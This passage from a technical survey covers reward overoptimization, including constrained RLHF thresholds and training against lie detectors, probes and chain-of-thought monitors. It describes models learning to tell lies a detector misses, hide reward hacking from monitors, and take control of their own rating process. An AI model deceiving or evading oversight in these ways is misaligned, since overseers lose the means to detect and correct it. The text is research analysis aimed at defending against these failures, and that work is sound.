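Suppose s = 7 and α = 0.5, and the average rating is 5 when λ = 0 and rises by one point for each unit of λ. After four rounds the weight is close to its final value. The company then adds training data that makes the chatbot more honest, so that it would average 7.5 without any weight on the judge:

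| Stage | λ | Average rating | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Round 2 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Round 3 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.75 |
| Settled | 2.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| New data, round 1 | 2.0 | 9.5 | 0.75 |
| New data, round 2 | 0.75 | 8.25 | 0.125 |
| New data, round 3 | 0.125 | 7.6 | 0 |
| Settled | 0 | 7.5 | 0 |

The weight reaches zero only when the chatbot would stay above the threshold without it. As long as usefulness and honesty conflict, the weight settles at a positive value that holds the rating at 7. That value is also the rate at which lowering the threshold slightly would increase usefulness, so at λ = 2 the gain would be about two units of usefulness per point. A weight that keeps rising is a sign that the chatbot cannot reach the threshold, and from then on the company is in effect maximizing the judge's rating.

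### Finding the point where a score stops helping

Constrained reinforcement learning is decades old, and in 2023 two groups applied it to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training a chatbot on a learned reward model. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used it specifically to prevent overoptimization, in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They set each proxy's threshold at its "proxy point", the value at which further increases start to lower true performance.

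They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One proxy, METEOR, measured how closely the line matched the wording of the real reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. The target was the average of six other measures of wording and variety. To find the proxy points, they trained models on one proxy at a time with no KL penalty and plotted the target against the proxy, and in both cases the target rose and then fell.

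The two proxies are correlated, so optimizing one also changes the other. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore fitted a surface to the target as a function of both scores and took its highest point, which differed from the point given by the two separate peaks. They used thresholds of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. Thresholds that accounted for the correlation worked better than those found one proxy at a time.

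Their objective reverses the usual roles. The model stays as close as possible to the reference policy, measured by KL divergence, provided that each proxy reaches its threshold. They tried two versions:

- With a minimum for each proxy, the weight falls once the score passes the threshold, but the score may keep drifting upwards as training continues on the other proxy. The intent score did this.
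- With an exact value for each proxy, the weight can turn negative and push a high score back down. This version hit both thresholds and did slightly better at the end of training.

Both beat ordinary training with fixed weights, which Moskovitz and colleagues also gave ten trial runs. In runs three times as long, the version with exact values was more stable than fixed weights. Lowering the thresholds by 10% gave faster progress at first but a lower plateau. Raising them by 10% gave worse results because the model moved away from the reference and pushed the proxies past the range in which they were useful.

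An exact target is an odd choice for a safety proxy. If the honesty rating rose above 7, a negative weight would train the chatbot to be rated less honest. That makes sense only if the company has evidence that ratings above 7 are mostly error.

The experiment is small, and Moskovitz and colleagues chose the six measures so that both proxies would overoptimize. So it supports using thresholds when a peak exists, but it doesn't show how often peaks exist. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the same procedure to a learned reward model and uses a gold model to locate the proxy point.

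Moskovitz and colleagues also found a way to choose thresholds with far less total training. A search algorithm adjusted the thresholds during a single run of twice the usual length, measuring the target each time the model reached a new pair of thresholds. This did well, but they caution that the range of achievable pairs was small, so the search may have started near a good one.

### Thresholds on harmlessness

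Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Safe RLHF*, set a threshold on safety. They asked crowdworkers to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to label an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy violation. They then trained a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels to score harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below. The safety labels make zero a natural threshold. Zero has no such meaning in an ordinary reward model, which learns only which of two answers is better.

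They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost under a limit. Their rule for the weight differs from the simple one above:

ln λ_new = ln λ + α × λ × (average cost − limit)

The weight changes faster when it is larger. In the first round, λ started at 1 and α was 0.01. An average cost 2 points above the limit would then double the weight in about 25 updates. An average cost 2 points below the limit would take about 50 updates to halve it and about 450 to bring it down to 0.1. Under this rule, the weight never reaches zero.

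Over three rounds, each with new data and retrained reward and cost models, the share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also found the final model more helpful than the original. The rounds included prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers, so the threshold explains only part of the improvement. Dai and colleagues tested the adjustable weight more directly by comparing it with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and the moderate ones still did worse than the adjustable weight.

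Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to stay under the cost limit, but they limited the average cost instead because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee the limit for each answer. Serious failures can go unnoticed in an average. If 90% of answers have a cost of −5 and 10% have a cost of 15, the average is −3, which meets the limit they set in the second and third rounds.

Dai and colleagues still used early stopping alongside the threshold. They compared checkpoints, using a small human evaluation and a separate pair of reward and cost models, to find one that was trained enough but not overoptimized.

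### Applying a threshold while the model writes

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) is inspired by Simon and proposes SITAlign, a method that needs no training. SITAlign follows Simon's idea only loosely, because it still maximizes one reward while requiring minimum scores on others. At each step it takes ten likely next tokens and uses sample completions to estimate the reward each would lead to. It then raises the probability of tokens that lead to high rewards. It sets the weight on each constrained reward with a quick approximation, since there is no time to adjust the weight over many rounds.

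To choose the threshold for harmlessness, the experimenters generated answers with a 7-billion-parameter model, scored them with a reward model on a scale from −36 to 0, and had GPT-4 judge which were harmless. More than 90% of answers scoring −12 or above were harmless, so they set the threshold at −12.

One experiment compared SITAlign with a method that maximizes a weighted sum of the rewards. On a set of safety prompts, SITAlign's answers won or tied on helpfulness 22.3% more often than the weighted method's when each was compared with the same baseline, as judged by GPT-4. SITAlign scored lower on harmlessness, which is the tradeoff a threshold is meant to make. Raising the threshold improved harmlessness slightly before it levelled off, while helpfulness fell.

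This evidence supports thresholds for everyday trade-offs more than for serious risks. Answers met the constraint if they won or tied on harmlessness in half of the comparisons, and a cut-off that leaves up to a tenth of passing answers harmful would be far too loose for dangerous requests. The paper also leaves open whether satisficing reduces overoptimization.

In constrained training, the weight and the score may swing back and forth around the threshold, a problem SITAlign avoids by not training. In theory, their averages over the run settle down, but the final model, which is the one the company uses, may not. Moskovitz and colleagues saw wide swings in one of their variants. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives an update rule that makes the final model converge, and not only the average, when training with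 a minimum score on each secondary preference. This guarantee applies to the proxy scores and doesn't correct errors in them.

### Setting the threshold

A threshold has to lie in a range where the developer has checked the proxy against the target. For the honesty chatbot, the company could proceed as follows:

1. Train a few trial versions to different average ratings, including some that are clearly too high.
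2. Measure honesty for each version with a held-out measure.
3. Find the rating at which honesty stops rising, and the lowest rating at which honesty is acceptable.
4. Set the threshold between the two, with a margin at each end for noise.

Suppose honesty peaks when the average rating is 8.2 and is acceptable from 7.0. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points and the company averages 400 of them at each check, the standard error is 0.1. A margin of two standard errors at each end leaves a target range of 7.2 to 8.0. With only 25 ratings per check, the margin would be 0.8 and the range would be empty. The company would then need more ratings or, if the range were still empty, a better judge. The lower part of the range is safer because the position of the peak is also uncertain and overshooting it usually does more harm than stopping short.

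The trial versions in step 1 matter because a proxy can be accurate on ordinary answers and wrong on optimized ones. The check behind SITAlign's −12 used answers that had not been optimized for a high score. Answers optimized to reach −12 may be of a different kind, so the 90% figure need not apply to them. Dai and colleagues reduced this risk by collecting answers from the newly trained model in each round and retraining the cost model on them. Even so, in the second and third rounds the cost model put about 15% of test answers on the wrong side of zero.

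First-pass selection needs a wider margin because it relies on a single answer's rating instead of an average. In the earlier example, where honesty and the judge's error vary equally, an answer's expected honesty is only half as far from average as its rating. To get answers one standard deviation more honest than average, the company would have to set the threshold two standard deviations of honesty above the average rating.

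### Passing for the wrong reason

A threshold doesn't constrain how the model reaches the required score. If a question is so hard that frank answers score at most 6, only answers that mislead the judge can reach a threshold of 8. This can happen on particular prompts even when the threshold is reasonable on average. Hiding a problem may also be easier than fixing it. Shah and colleagues warn that using a monitor as a training signal could lead a system to hide bad behaviour instead of removing it. Well-hidden bad behaviour passes a threshold as easily as good behaviour does.

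In constrained training, maximizing the other objective can also favor answers that the safety judge wrongly passes, even though the safety score only has to meet a threshold. Suppose a user asks for something dangerous and, of 1,000 possible answers, 900 are refusals that the judge rates safe, 95 are harmful answers that it rates unsafe, and 5 are harmful answers that it wrongly rates safe. Returning the first answer that passes gives a harmful one about 0.6% of the time. Choosing the most helpful answer that passes gives one of the five every time, because complying is more helpful than refusing. Moskovitz and colleagues avoid this problem because their remaining objective is to stay close to the reference policy.

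### Capping the average under heavy-tailed error

Staying close to the reference policy creates a different problem when the proxy's error is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues consider training that maximizes a bounded function of the average proxy score with a KL penalty. (Their formula has a plus sign before the divergence, where a penalty needs a minus.) Because the function is bounded, raising the average score eventually adds little to the objective, and the best way to improve it further is to shrink the divergence. Under heavy-tailed error, this need not lower the average score, so every near-optimal policy leaves the quality the proxy is meant to measure close to its starting value.

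In the earlier scoring-bug example, where one answer in a million gets a score of one million, suppose the company wants to raise the average score by 3 points. Raising the probability of the buggy answer to four in a million would do this, and it requires a divergence of about 0.0000025 nats. If the ordinary scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, getting the same increase by improving ordinary answers would require about 1.1 nats. Training that minimizes divergence subject to a threshold on the average would therefore use the bug if it found it.

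Moskovitz and colleagues used an objective of this form. Their scores were bounded, so no single answer could affect the result much, but if the scores were unbounded, one extreme score could dominate the objective.

The remedy, as before, is to cap each answer's score before averaging. Capping the average looks similar in a training script, but unlike capping each answer, it rewards a policy for doing almost nothing.

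### A satisficer may still maximize

A satisficing agent that accepts any plan scoring at least 7 may still choose an extreme plan, because it is indifferent between a modest plan and an extreme one that both pass. It may also hand the task to a maximizer, since that passes too. This leaves a gap in the argument sometimes made for satisficing AI agents, that an agent satisfied with a modest score has no reason to take extreme measures.

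Uncertainty makes this worse. Suppose ordinary work has a 95% chance of passing the threshold, and taking control of the rating process has a 99.9% chance. An agent that maximizes its probability of passing will prefer to take control, even though the threshold is modest.

The agent's behavior depends on how it chooses among plans that meet the threshold. If it samples from a trusted distribution until a plan passes, extreme plans that pass stay as rare relative to other passing plans as they were in that distribution. Kwa and colleagues similarly model a satisficer as taking acceptable actions at random, so their results on selecting above a threshold apply to it.

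### When a threshold beats early stopping

If a developer sets a threshold on the average score of a single proxy and has no other objective, the result is much the same as early stopping. Minimizing the KL divergence subject to an average score of at least s gives the same policy as a KL penalty with β = 1/λ, where λ is the final weight on the score. In the three-response example, a threshold of 0.37 on the judge's average score is equivalent to β = 0.8, where the true value peaks. Stopping an unpenalized run when the average reaches 0.37 should end near that policy, though not necessarily at it. The hard part of each method is choosing the threshold, β or stopping point.

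A threshold has an advantage in three situations:

- The developer trains on several proxies that stop being useful at different times. Stopping the whole run when the first one peaks wastes the others, and continuing overoptimizes it. *The Perfect Blend*, which covers training on many tasks at once, calls a uniform stopping point impractical for this reason. Separate thresholds let each proxy drop out at its own point.
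- Training on usefulness continues after the safety score is good enough. If the company simply stopped training on honesty, later training could undo the gain without any correction. With a constraint, the weight rises again as soon as the rating falls below 7.
- Scores above the threshold are mostly error, and the developer can cap each answer's score. In the three-response example the best true value that any KL penalty reaches with the full score is about 0.20, whereas the capped score allows up to 0.97. Early stopping limits how far the policy moves, but the cap also changes which answers it moves towards.

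Early stopping is better than a threshold when the proxy becomes less reliable during training even though the score stays the same. A chatbot held at an average rating of 7 can gradually replace honest answers with answers that only look honest, without much change in the rating or the weight. A held-out measure can catch this, so a developer who trains with a threshold still needs to save checkpoints and be ready to return to an earlier one.

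## Training against detectors of deception and misbehaviour

A developer who stops training partway relies on a held-out measure to tell whether the target is still improving. For honesty, the most informative measure may be a detector that uses more than the chatbot's answers. This could be a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the network's internal activations whether the model is being deceptive, or a monitor, a second language model that reads the first model's chain of thought. Training against such a detector makes it the safety proxy. Overoptimization then does more harm than usual, because the developer loses both the improvement in honesty and the means of detecting that loss.

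### Labelling preferences with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested when this happens. Their setting has two kinds of labeller. Low-cost labellers do not notice lies and tend to prefer a pleasing lie to the truth. High-cost labellers recognize lies, but the developer cannot afford to have them check everything. The procedure has four steps:

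1. High-cost labellers mark a small share of the responses, usually 5%, as truthful or deceptive.
2. The developer trains a probe on these labels.
3. The probe checks the remaining responses. High-cost labellers review whatever it flags, and low-cost labellers judge the rest.
4. The developer trains the chatbot on the resulting preferences.

Using a detector to choose which responses to review lets expensive labellers find more lies with the same number of reviews. Suppose 1% of responses are lies, and the detector flags 80% of the lies and 1% of the honest responses. The labellers then review about 1.8% of all responses and find 80% of the lies. If they reviewed the same number at random, they would find about 1.8% of the lies.

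Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each containing background facts, a question, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicts the facts. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to under-age users, the chief financial officer asks the chatbot whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer is that nothing has.

Simulated labellers then chose between the two answers. They valued a truthful answer at 1, a lie that the detector flagged at −1, and a lie that it missed at 2. With these values, a labeller has a 73% chance of preferring an undetected lie to the truth. The same formula gives about 12% for a detected lie, although the paper states 5%.

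The most rewarding policy is therefore to lie without being caught, and the procedure does not remove that incentive. But if a model cannot tell which lies the detector will miss, and the detector catches a share t of lies, lying earns 2 − 3t on average, which is less than the 1 for honesty whenever t is above a third. So if a model trained against a detector that catches two thirds of lies still lies most of the time, it must have learned something about which lies the detector misses.

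### The accuracy of the detector

Cundy and Gleave mainly trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, using two methods. With GRPO, the model writes eight answers to each prompt and a reward model trained on the labels scores them, so the model can explore and find out what pays. With direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from the fixed pairs in the dataset and never gets feedback on answers of its own. GPT-4o then judged whether the trained model's answers to new prompts were deceptive, and agreed with human labels 91% of the time. Three of the resulting models show the range of outcomes:

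| Training method | Lies the detector caught in the data | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Cundy and Gleave's original model lied on 22% of prompts, partly because some of the background texts tell the assistant that outsiders have taken control of it and are forcing it to lie. The first and third models are therefore more honest than the original.

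With GRPO, the share of deceptive answers jumped to more than 85% once the detector's catch rate fell below about 70% to 75%, and nearly all of those answers passed the detector used in training. The threshold is nearer 60% in an appendix, so its exact position is uncertain. With DPO, deception increased smoothly as the detector got worse and stayed below 25% at realistic catch rates.

A higher catch rate brings more false alarms. The detector caught about 68% of lies when it flagged 0.1% of truthful answers, and about 91% when it flagged 1%. To catch more than 99%, it had to flag over 10% of truthful answers. With 60,000 truthful answers, those settings would send 60, 600 and more than 6,000 of them to expensive labellers unnecessarily. A developer who wants to save money therefore has a reason to choose the lower catch rates, at which GRPO produced deceptive models.

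An accurate detector seems to help partly because it misses few lies, so the reward model has few examples of rewarded lies to learn from. Among 60,000 lies, a detector that catches 91% misses 5,400, while one that catches 68% misses 19,200. Cundy and Gleave checked this with a stronger reward model that they trained directly on the values −1, 1 and 2. It identified about 35% of undetected lies when the detector caught 88%, and about 55% when the detector caught 70%. The trained language model's deception rate rose from about 25% to about 90% between those two settings. They doubt that the modest gain in identifying lies can explain the whole increase.

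The stronger reward model also produced more deception at a given catch rate, and the switch to honesty came only at catch rates above about 75%. This suggests that developers with better reward models or more data would need a better detector to get the same result.

### The KL coefficient

Cundy and Gleave also varied β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Their reference policy was the model after ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers. When the detector caught about 68% of lies, deception fell towards zero as β rose. When β was below 0.05, about 90% of responses were lies that the detector missed, and the responses became less varied and less fluent. When the detector caught about 91% of lies, β mattered much less. With DPO it made no significant difference, and the deception rate stayed below 10% even at very small values of β.

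The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty helps separate the effect of β from the effect of detector accuracy. Suppose the reference policy tells the truth 80% of the time and lies 20% of the time, and the reward model reproduces the labels exactly, so an undetected lie gets a reward 1 higher than the truth. With the 68% detector, 6.4% of the reference policy's responses are undetected lies. These become more common than truthful responses in the best policy when e^(1/β) exceeds 12.5, or when β is below about 0.4. With the 91% detector, only 1.8% of the reference policy's responses are undetected lies, and β must be below about 0.26.

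With an exact reward model, the better detector would therefore help only slightly, and the model would lie at β = 0.05 with either detector. In the experiment, however, the better detector kept the model mostly honest, which supports the explanation that the reward model had not learned to recognize the few lies the detector missed. This protection depends on the reward model failing to recognize those lies, whereas the protection from a large β does not. But the experiment could not measure how much useful change a strong penalty prevents, because the dataset has no score for how useful an answer is.

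The deceptive GRPO model's answers scored below the alarm threshold used in training, but many scored well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold could still have caught them, though with more false alarms. Lowering the threshold would have worked less well on the DPO model. Its scores were also high, but 85% of its answers were truthful, so most of the extra alarms would have been false.

Cundy and Gleave also tried a cheaper version of the procedure, in which flagged answers automatically get the low reward without human review. This would save about 48,600 expensive labels in a typical run. Results were similar when the detector caught 50% to 90% of lies, but in preliminary runs, deception rose again when it caught more than 90%. They suggest that the truthful answers wrongly penalized at those settings gave the reward model extra information about the detector. Without human review,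 the most sensitive detector may not be the safest one to train on.

### Probes and monitors in coding tasks

The simulated labellers in the lie-detector experiment rewarded deception by design. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes a second FAR.AI study, *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), in which misbehaviour arose without such labellers. The study trained models by reinforcement learning on coding problems, where they naturally learned to pass the tests without solving the problem. The training also penalized answers that set off a deception probe, which the researchers had built from data on other subjects. Some settings produced models that still misbehaved without setting off the probe. Strong KL regularization combined with a strong probe penalty produced honest models.

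The same KL formula suggests why both might be necessary. Take a coding problem that the model cannot solve. The reference policy makes an honest attempt 90% of the time, for a reward of 0. It cheats in a way that the probe would flag 9.9% of the time and in a way that the probe would miss 0.1% of the time. Passing the tests by cheating earns 2, less any penalty from the probe. The ideal policy is then:

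| Probe penalty | β | Honest | Flagged cheating | Missed cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 55% | 45% | 0.5% |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04% | 99% | 1% |
| 4 | 1 | 98% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 4% | about 0% | 96% |

Under the KL penalty alone, ordinary cheating still increases reward. The probe penalty alone lets the cheating that the probe misses take over, even though it started out a hundred times rarer. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on missed cheating being rare in the reference policy. If the reference policy cheated undetectably 10% of the time, the trained policy would do so 45% of the time with a penalty of 4 and β = 1.

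Training against monitors of reasoning follows the same pattern. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that penalizing the thoughts a monitor flagged left most of the misbehaviour in place but made it harder to see. Early in training, the penalty produced a more capable agent that cheated no more than the baseline, which the paper calls a strict improvement (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *The Most Forbidden Technique*, 2025). Later, the agent learned to get past the monitor. Stopping early would have kept the gain, but the monitor's score could not have shown when to stop.

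### The case against training on detectors

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2022 that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts selects partly for more aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. Mowshowitz turns this into a rule that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the process that produced it or on the tools for analysing that process. Developers use those tools to find out that a model is misbehaving, and training on them destroys that information in the cases where it matters most.

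Mowshowitz's rule is hard to follow completely, as he says, because any use of the monitor's findings that influences a model applies some pressure. If developers fix the loopholes a monitor reveals, only those it cannot reveal remain, and training may drift towards them. OpenAI acknowledged this possibility but had found no evidence of it.

In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), Steven Byrnes calls their argument entirely right for language models, unless tools for reading models' internals become thorough enough to catch every problematic thought, which he thinks is unlikely. He makes a narrow exception for systems built more like brains, which store beliefs and desires separately. A signal read from the beliefs could then update only the desires, so training would not directly push the beliefs towards a form that the detector misreads.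 He later added a correction that if the system happened upon a deceptive plan that the detector missed, the reward would still make it repeat the plan. Language models do not have this separation, so the exception does not help developers today.

In the comments on Neel Nanda's post (below), Bronson Schoen objects that training on a model's internals leaves developers nothing further upstream to check. A developer who trains on outputs can still check the reasoning, and one who trains on the reasoning can perhaps still check the internals. After training on the internals, he argues, the obvious explanation for a clean result is that the misbehaviour has become invisible. He expects companies to assume that a useful technique doesn't hide misbehaviour until someone proves that it does, and he thinks the burden of proof should be reversed.

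### The case for using some detectors

Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies model internals, disagrees with a general ban on using internals in training. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* he argues that all training applies pressure to some proxy for good behaviour, and that there is no reason in principle to allow training on outputs but forbid training on internals. Internals might also reveal things outputs cannot, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. He doubts that developers would lose much by training on internals, since he does not yet trust any lie detector enough to use it as a final test.

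He accepts that some ways of training on a detector are more dangerous than others:

- If the main task rewards misbehaviour and nothing else works, a detector has to withstand everything that training throws at it. If good behaviour is nearly as easy to learn, the detector only has to make misbehaviour the harder path.
- A frozen probe may stop working on the trained model, but a developer can probably train a new probe afterwards and use it as a check. Retraining the probe every hundred steps would give better results in training, but Nanda expects it eventually to produce a model that no probe can read.
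- Training can use a probe's score as a reward, or it can pass gradients through the probe, which tell the network exactly how to change its activations to lower the score. Nanda worries less about the reward.

One commenter disputes the last point and expects reinforcement learning on the score to be worse than training with gradients through the probe, because gradients through one probe probably disable only that probe, while a model that learns to evade it through reinforcement learning may evade other probes too. Nanda answers most such questions by saying that researchers should run the experiments.

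*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* goes further and supports training on some detectors, perhaps many, provided that they fail in different ways and that others are kept out of training. Its best evidence for using varied detectors comes from an Anthropic experiment that trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to do a harmful coding task covertly. When trained against a monitor of either its output or its reasoning, the model used its reasoning to get better at the task. When trained against both monitors at once, it could not do this without setting off the reasoning monitor. In OpenAI's experiment, by contrast, the monitor saw the reasoning but not the actions. The essay repeats Josh Levy's suggestion that a monitor with access to both might have made honest work the easier option.

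The essay also favours alternatives to penalising misbehaviour. A judge that detects a problem could describe it at several levels of generality, and the developer could turn these descriptions into principles and train the model to reason from them. The hope is that the model learns to avoid the whole class of behaviour, including cases that no detector would flag. This is plausible, but the essay reports no results for it.

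Commenters' strongest objections concerned held-out detectors. The essay considers it plausible that a developer with enough varied detectors could train on all of them. One reader replied that doing without a held-out check should count as an emergency measure. The author answered that people can also judge a training method by thinking through what it rewards, and that parents don't avoid teaching their children in order to test them later. The analogy is weak because parents see their children in many situations they never prepared them for, while a developer who has trained on every available detector has no equivalent check.

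Nanda and the essay's author agree more than the titles of their posts suggest, since both want to keep some detectors out of training. They disagree mainly about whether training on a detector usually leads to honesty or to evasion, and that seems to depend on what the rest of the reward encourages. *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, a 2026 paper that the essay discusses, sorts rewards on the chain of thought by whether they agree with the reward on the output, are unrelated to it, or conflict with it. Training with conflicting rewards made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Cundy and Gleave's labels are a clear case of conflict, because they punish a detected lie but reward an undetected one more than the truth. A developer who can remove the reward for misbehaviour should do that before adding a detector.

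### Byrnes's dilemma

In an exchange related to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Byrnes argues that stopping partway may not work over a long period for systems that keep learning after deployment. Such a system would need regular alignment training to keep what it learns from eroding its good conduct. If that training uses a fixed judge and pushes hard, Byrnes expects the system to find answers that fool the judge. If it pushes weakly, as with a traditional KL penalty, he expects the system to drift gradually until small corrections can no longer restore its good conduct.

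The author replies that drift and correction could settle into a stable cycle. People keep learning for decades without losing their values, because they mostly learn in order to pursue those values and notice when the results conflict with them. The cycle would be more likely to hold with several different proxies, such as a fixed judge and the system's own reading of a written constitution, and with targeted training instead of simple penalties. Byrnes had already objected to relying on the system's own reading. That reading works in current models because they generalize from human writing, where people who promise honesty are usually honest, and it becomes less reliable as the weights move away from that starting point.

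The disagreement is about whether a round of correction removes more when the system has drifted further. Suppose each period of learning moves the system one unit away from good conduct. If each round of correction removes half of the accumulated distance, the distance after each correction settles at one unit. If each round removes a tenth, it settles at nine. But if each round can remove only half a unit, however far the system has moved, the distance grows by half a unit each time without limit. Byrnes in effect expects the last case and the author expects one of the first two, though neither offers measurements.

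A KL penalty measured from the original trusted model, rather than from the latest version of the system, would limit the drift as well as the correction, but the KL budget would then have to cover everything useful the system learns. A developer could also replace the judge from time to time, which answers the objection about a fixed judge, but each new judge needs fresh evidence about honesty that the system has not already learned to imitate.

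### From small models and constructed tasks to large ones

Cundy and Gleave's conditions for training on a lie detector are that the detector catches more than 90% of lies, the training method limits exploration (as DPO does), strong regularization keeps the model close to an honest reference model, and additional monitoring is kept out of training. They expect these factors to matter in other settings, but they don't expect the exact thresholds to carry over, since those come from one dataset and from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. There was no clear trend across the three model sizes.

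Larger models could do better or worse. Detectors improve with model size, and the chance that the detector scores a random lie above a random truthful answer rose from 0.981 for the smallest model to 0.995 for one with 70 billion parameters. But larger models also need fewer examples to learn, so a larger reward model might learn to recognize undetected lies even when the detector misses very few. The result with the stronger reward model suggests this effect could be large.

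The catch rates also overstate how well such a detector would work in practice. Cundy and Gleave measured them on the same dataset they used to train the detector, where lies directly contradict facts in the prompt. A company would have to detect subtler deception in conversations unlike the training examples, and would know the catch rate much less precisely. A rate measured before a model is trained against the detector is also a poor guide to the lies the model tells afterwards, as with the model that lied 93% of the time.

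Strong regularization may be the hardest condition to meet. Cundy and Gleave doubt that a KL penalty as strong as theirs is practical for frontier models, because developers of reasoning models use ever smaller coefficients. *Scaling Up RL* uses a coefficient of 0.0001, which is 500 times smaller than the value below which Cundy and Gleave's GRPO models mostly lied. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the rewards and the penalty calculations differ, but a company that adds a lie detector to an existing training recipe would probably use too little regularization. DPO avoids that problem in these experiments, but it lacks the exploration that makes reinforcement learning effective on difficult tasks.

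The lie-detector experiment did not test an important risk, that training against a probe on the model's own internals could stop other probes from working. The detector scored each response by running it through the original model, not the model in training, so the trained model could not affect the score by changing its own activations. Nanda lists whether other probes would keep working as an open question, along with whether a new probe would work after training against a frozen one. Until researchers answer these questions for models of the size that companies deploy, a developer who trains against one probe should test the others on examples of deception whose labels do not come from any probe.

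## Choosing among many training runs by a safety score

A developer who keeps a detector out of training can still use it to choose among finished models. The company behind the honesty chatbot might train twenty versions, run MASK on each, and release the one with the highest score. MASK never affects the weights, but the choice favours whatever raises the MASK score, whether or not that is honesty. This selection pressure grows with the number of versions, and it grows faster if the company designs each new version after seeing the earlier scores.

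### Keeping the first model that passes

Keeping the first model that passes a test, as in MacDermott's example from the first section, is the mildest form of selection. If one recipe in ten produces an aligned model, and the test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, each run passes with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. The developer needs about 5.6 runs on average to get a passing model, which has a 50% chance of being aligned. After training against a test that is easy to get around, the chance is about 10%.

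The odds that a model is aligned start at 1 to 9, and passing the test multiplies them by 9, because aligned models are nine times as likely to pass. A second, independent test of the same quality would multiply them by 9 again, so a model that passed both would have a 90% chance of being aligned. Finding one would take about 11 runs. Filtering achieves little when the test is poor and the starting rate is low. If 1% of recipes work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, a passing model has a 2% chance of being aligned.

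The example also assumes that recipes succeed or fail independently, although the same researchers usually devise them from the same ideas. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be fairly easy, with 20% of recipes working, or hard, with none working. The average is still 10%. But a developer who keeps trying will eventually get a pass in either case, and the chance that the passing model is aligned falls to about 35%. The chance also depends on the number of failed runs. It is 50% if the first run passes, but about 19% if ten runs fail first. A developer who reports only the passing model therefore leaves out evidence about whether that model is aligned.

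### When training on the test does better

Critics of MacDermott's argument reply that training on a test changes two things at once. It weakens the test as evidence, but it may also raise the share of aligned models. With invented numbers for three cases:

| | Aligned before testing | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Runs until a pass | Passing model is aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
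| Test used only for checking | 10% | 90% | 10% | 5.6 | 50% |
| Training only defeats the test | 10% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 10% |
| Training also improves conduct | 40% | 90% | 50% | 1.5 | 55% |

Training on the test is better when it raises the odds of alignment by a larger factor than it weakens the evidence from a pass. Where training also improves conduct, the odds before testing rise sixfold, from 1:9 to 2:3, while a pass multiplies them by 1.8 instead of 9, a fivefold loss. A developer who can afford only one or two large training runs may have to release a model that failed, so the share of aligned models matters more than the quality of the test.

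Training on a test can also turn a pass into evidence of misalignment. Suppose the test fails models that admit to many mistakes. A mostly aligned model will admit its small faults, while a misaligned one can learn to admit nothing and so pass.

The critics' point is sound, but a developer can't use it to tell which case they are in. Training on the test is more likely to help early, while the model is too weak to fake a pass, and more likely to teach evasion once it can. This is hard to check because the developer would need another measure of alignment to fill in the table.

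### How much the best of many overstates

Developers usually keep the model with the highest safety score rather than the first one that passes. That score is too high on average, for the same reason that the best checkpoint's score within a run is too high. The bias can be larger here because a search over runs can involve far more candidates.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula. If the developer tests K candidates on a fresh set of items and picks the best, its measured gain overstates its true gain on average by

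(1 − h²) × σ × κ

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is how many standard deviations the best of K normal draws lies above the mean. For 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates, κ is about 1.5, 2.5 and 3.2. The table takes a measurement noise of 2 points and compares candidates that are all equally good with candidates whose true quality also varies by 2 points:

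| Candidates | Equally good: overstatement | Varying quality: measured lead over the average | Part of that lead that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 9.2 | 4.6 |

If candidates vary in quality, choosing the highest-scoring one from a larger pool still finds a better model, but the developer can't assume its score is accurate.

Choosing the run with the highest score favours runs that benefit from test noise and runs that the judge overrates. The developer can correct for the noise by scoring the winner again on new items, but this does not correct for the judge's error. Suppose runs differ in honesty, in how much the judge overrates them, and in test noise, each with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest-scoring of 150 runs will be about 9.2 points above average. Retesting it on new items would remove about 3.1 of those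 points. Half of the remaining 6.1 points would come from honesty and half from the judge's error.

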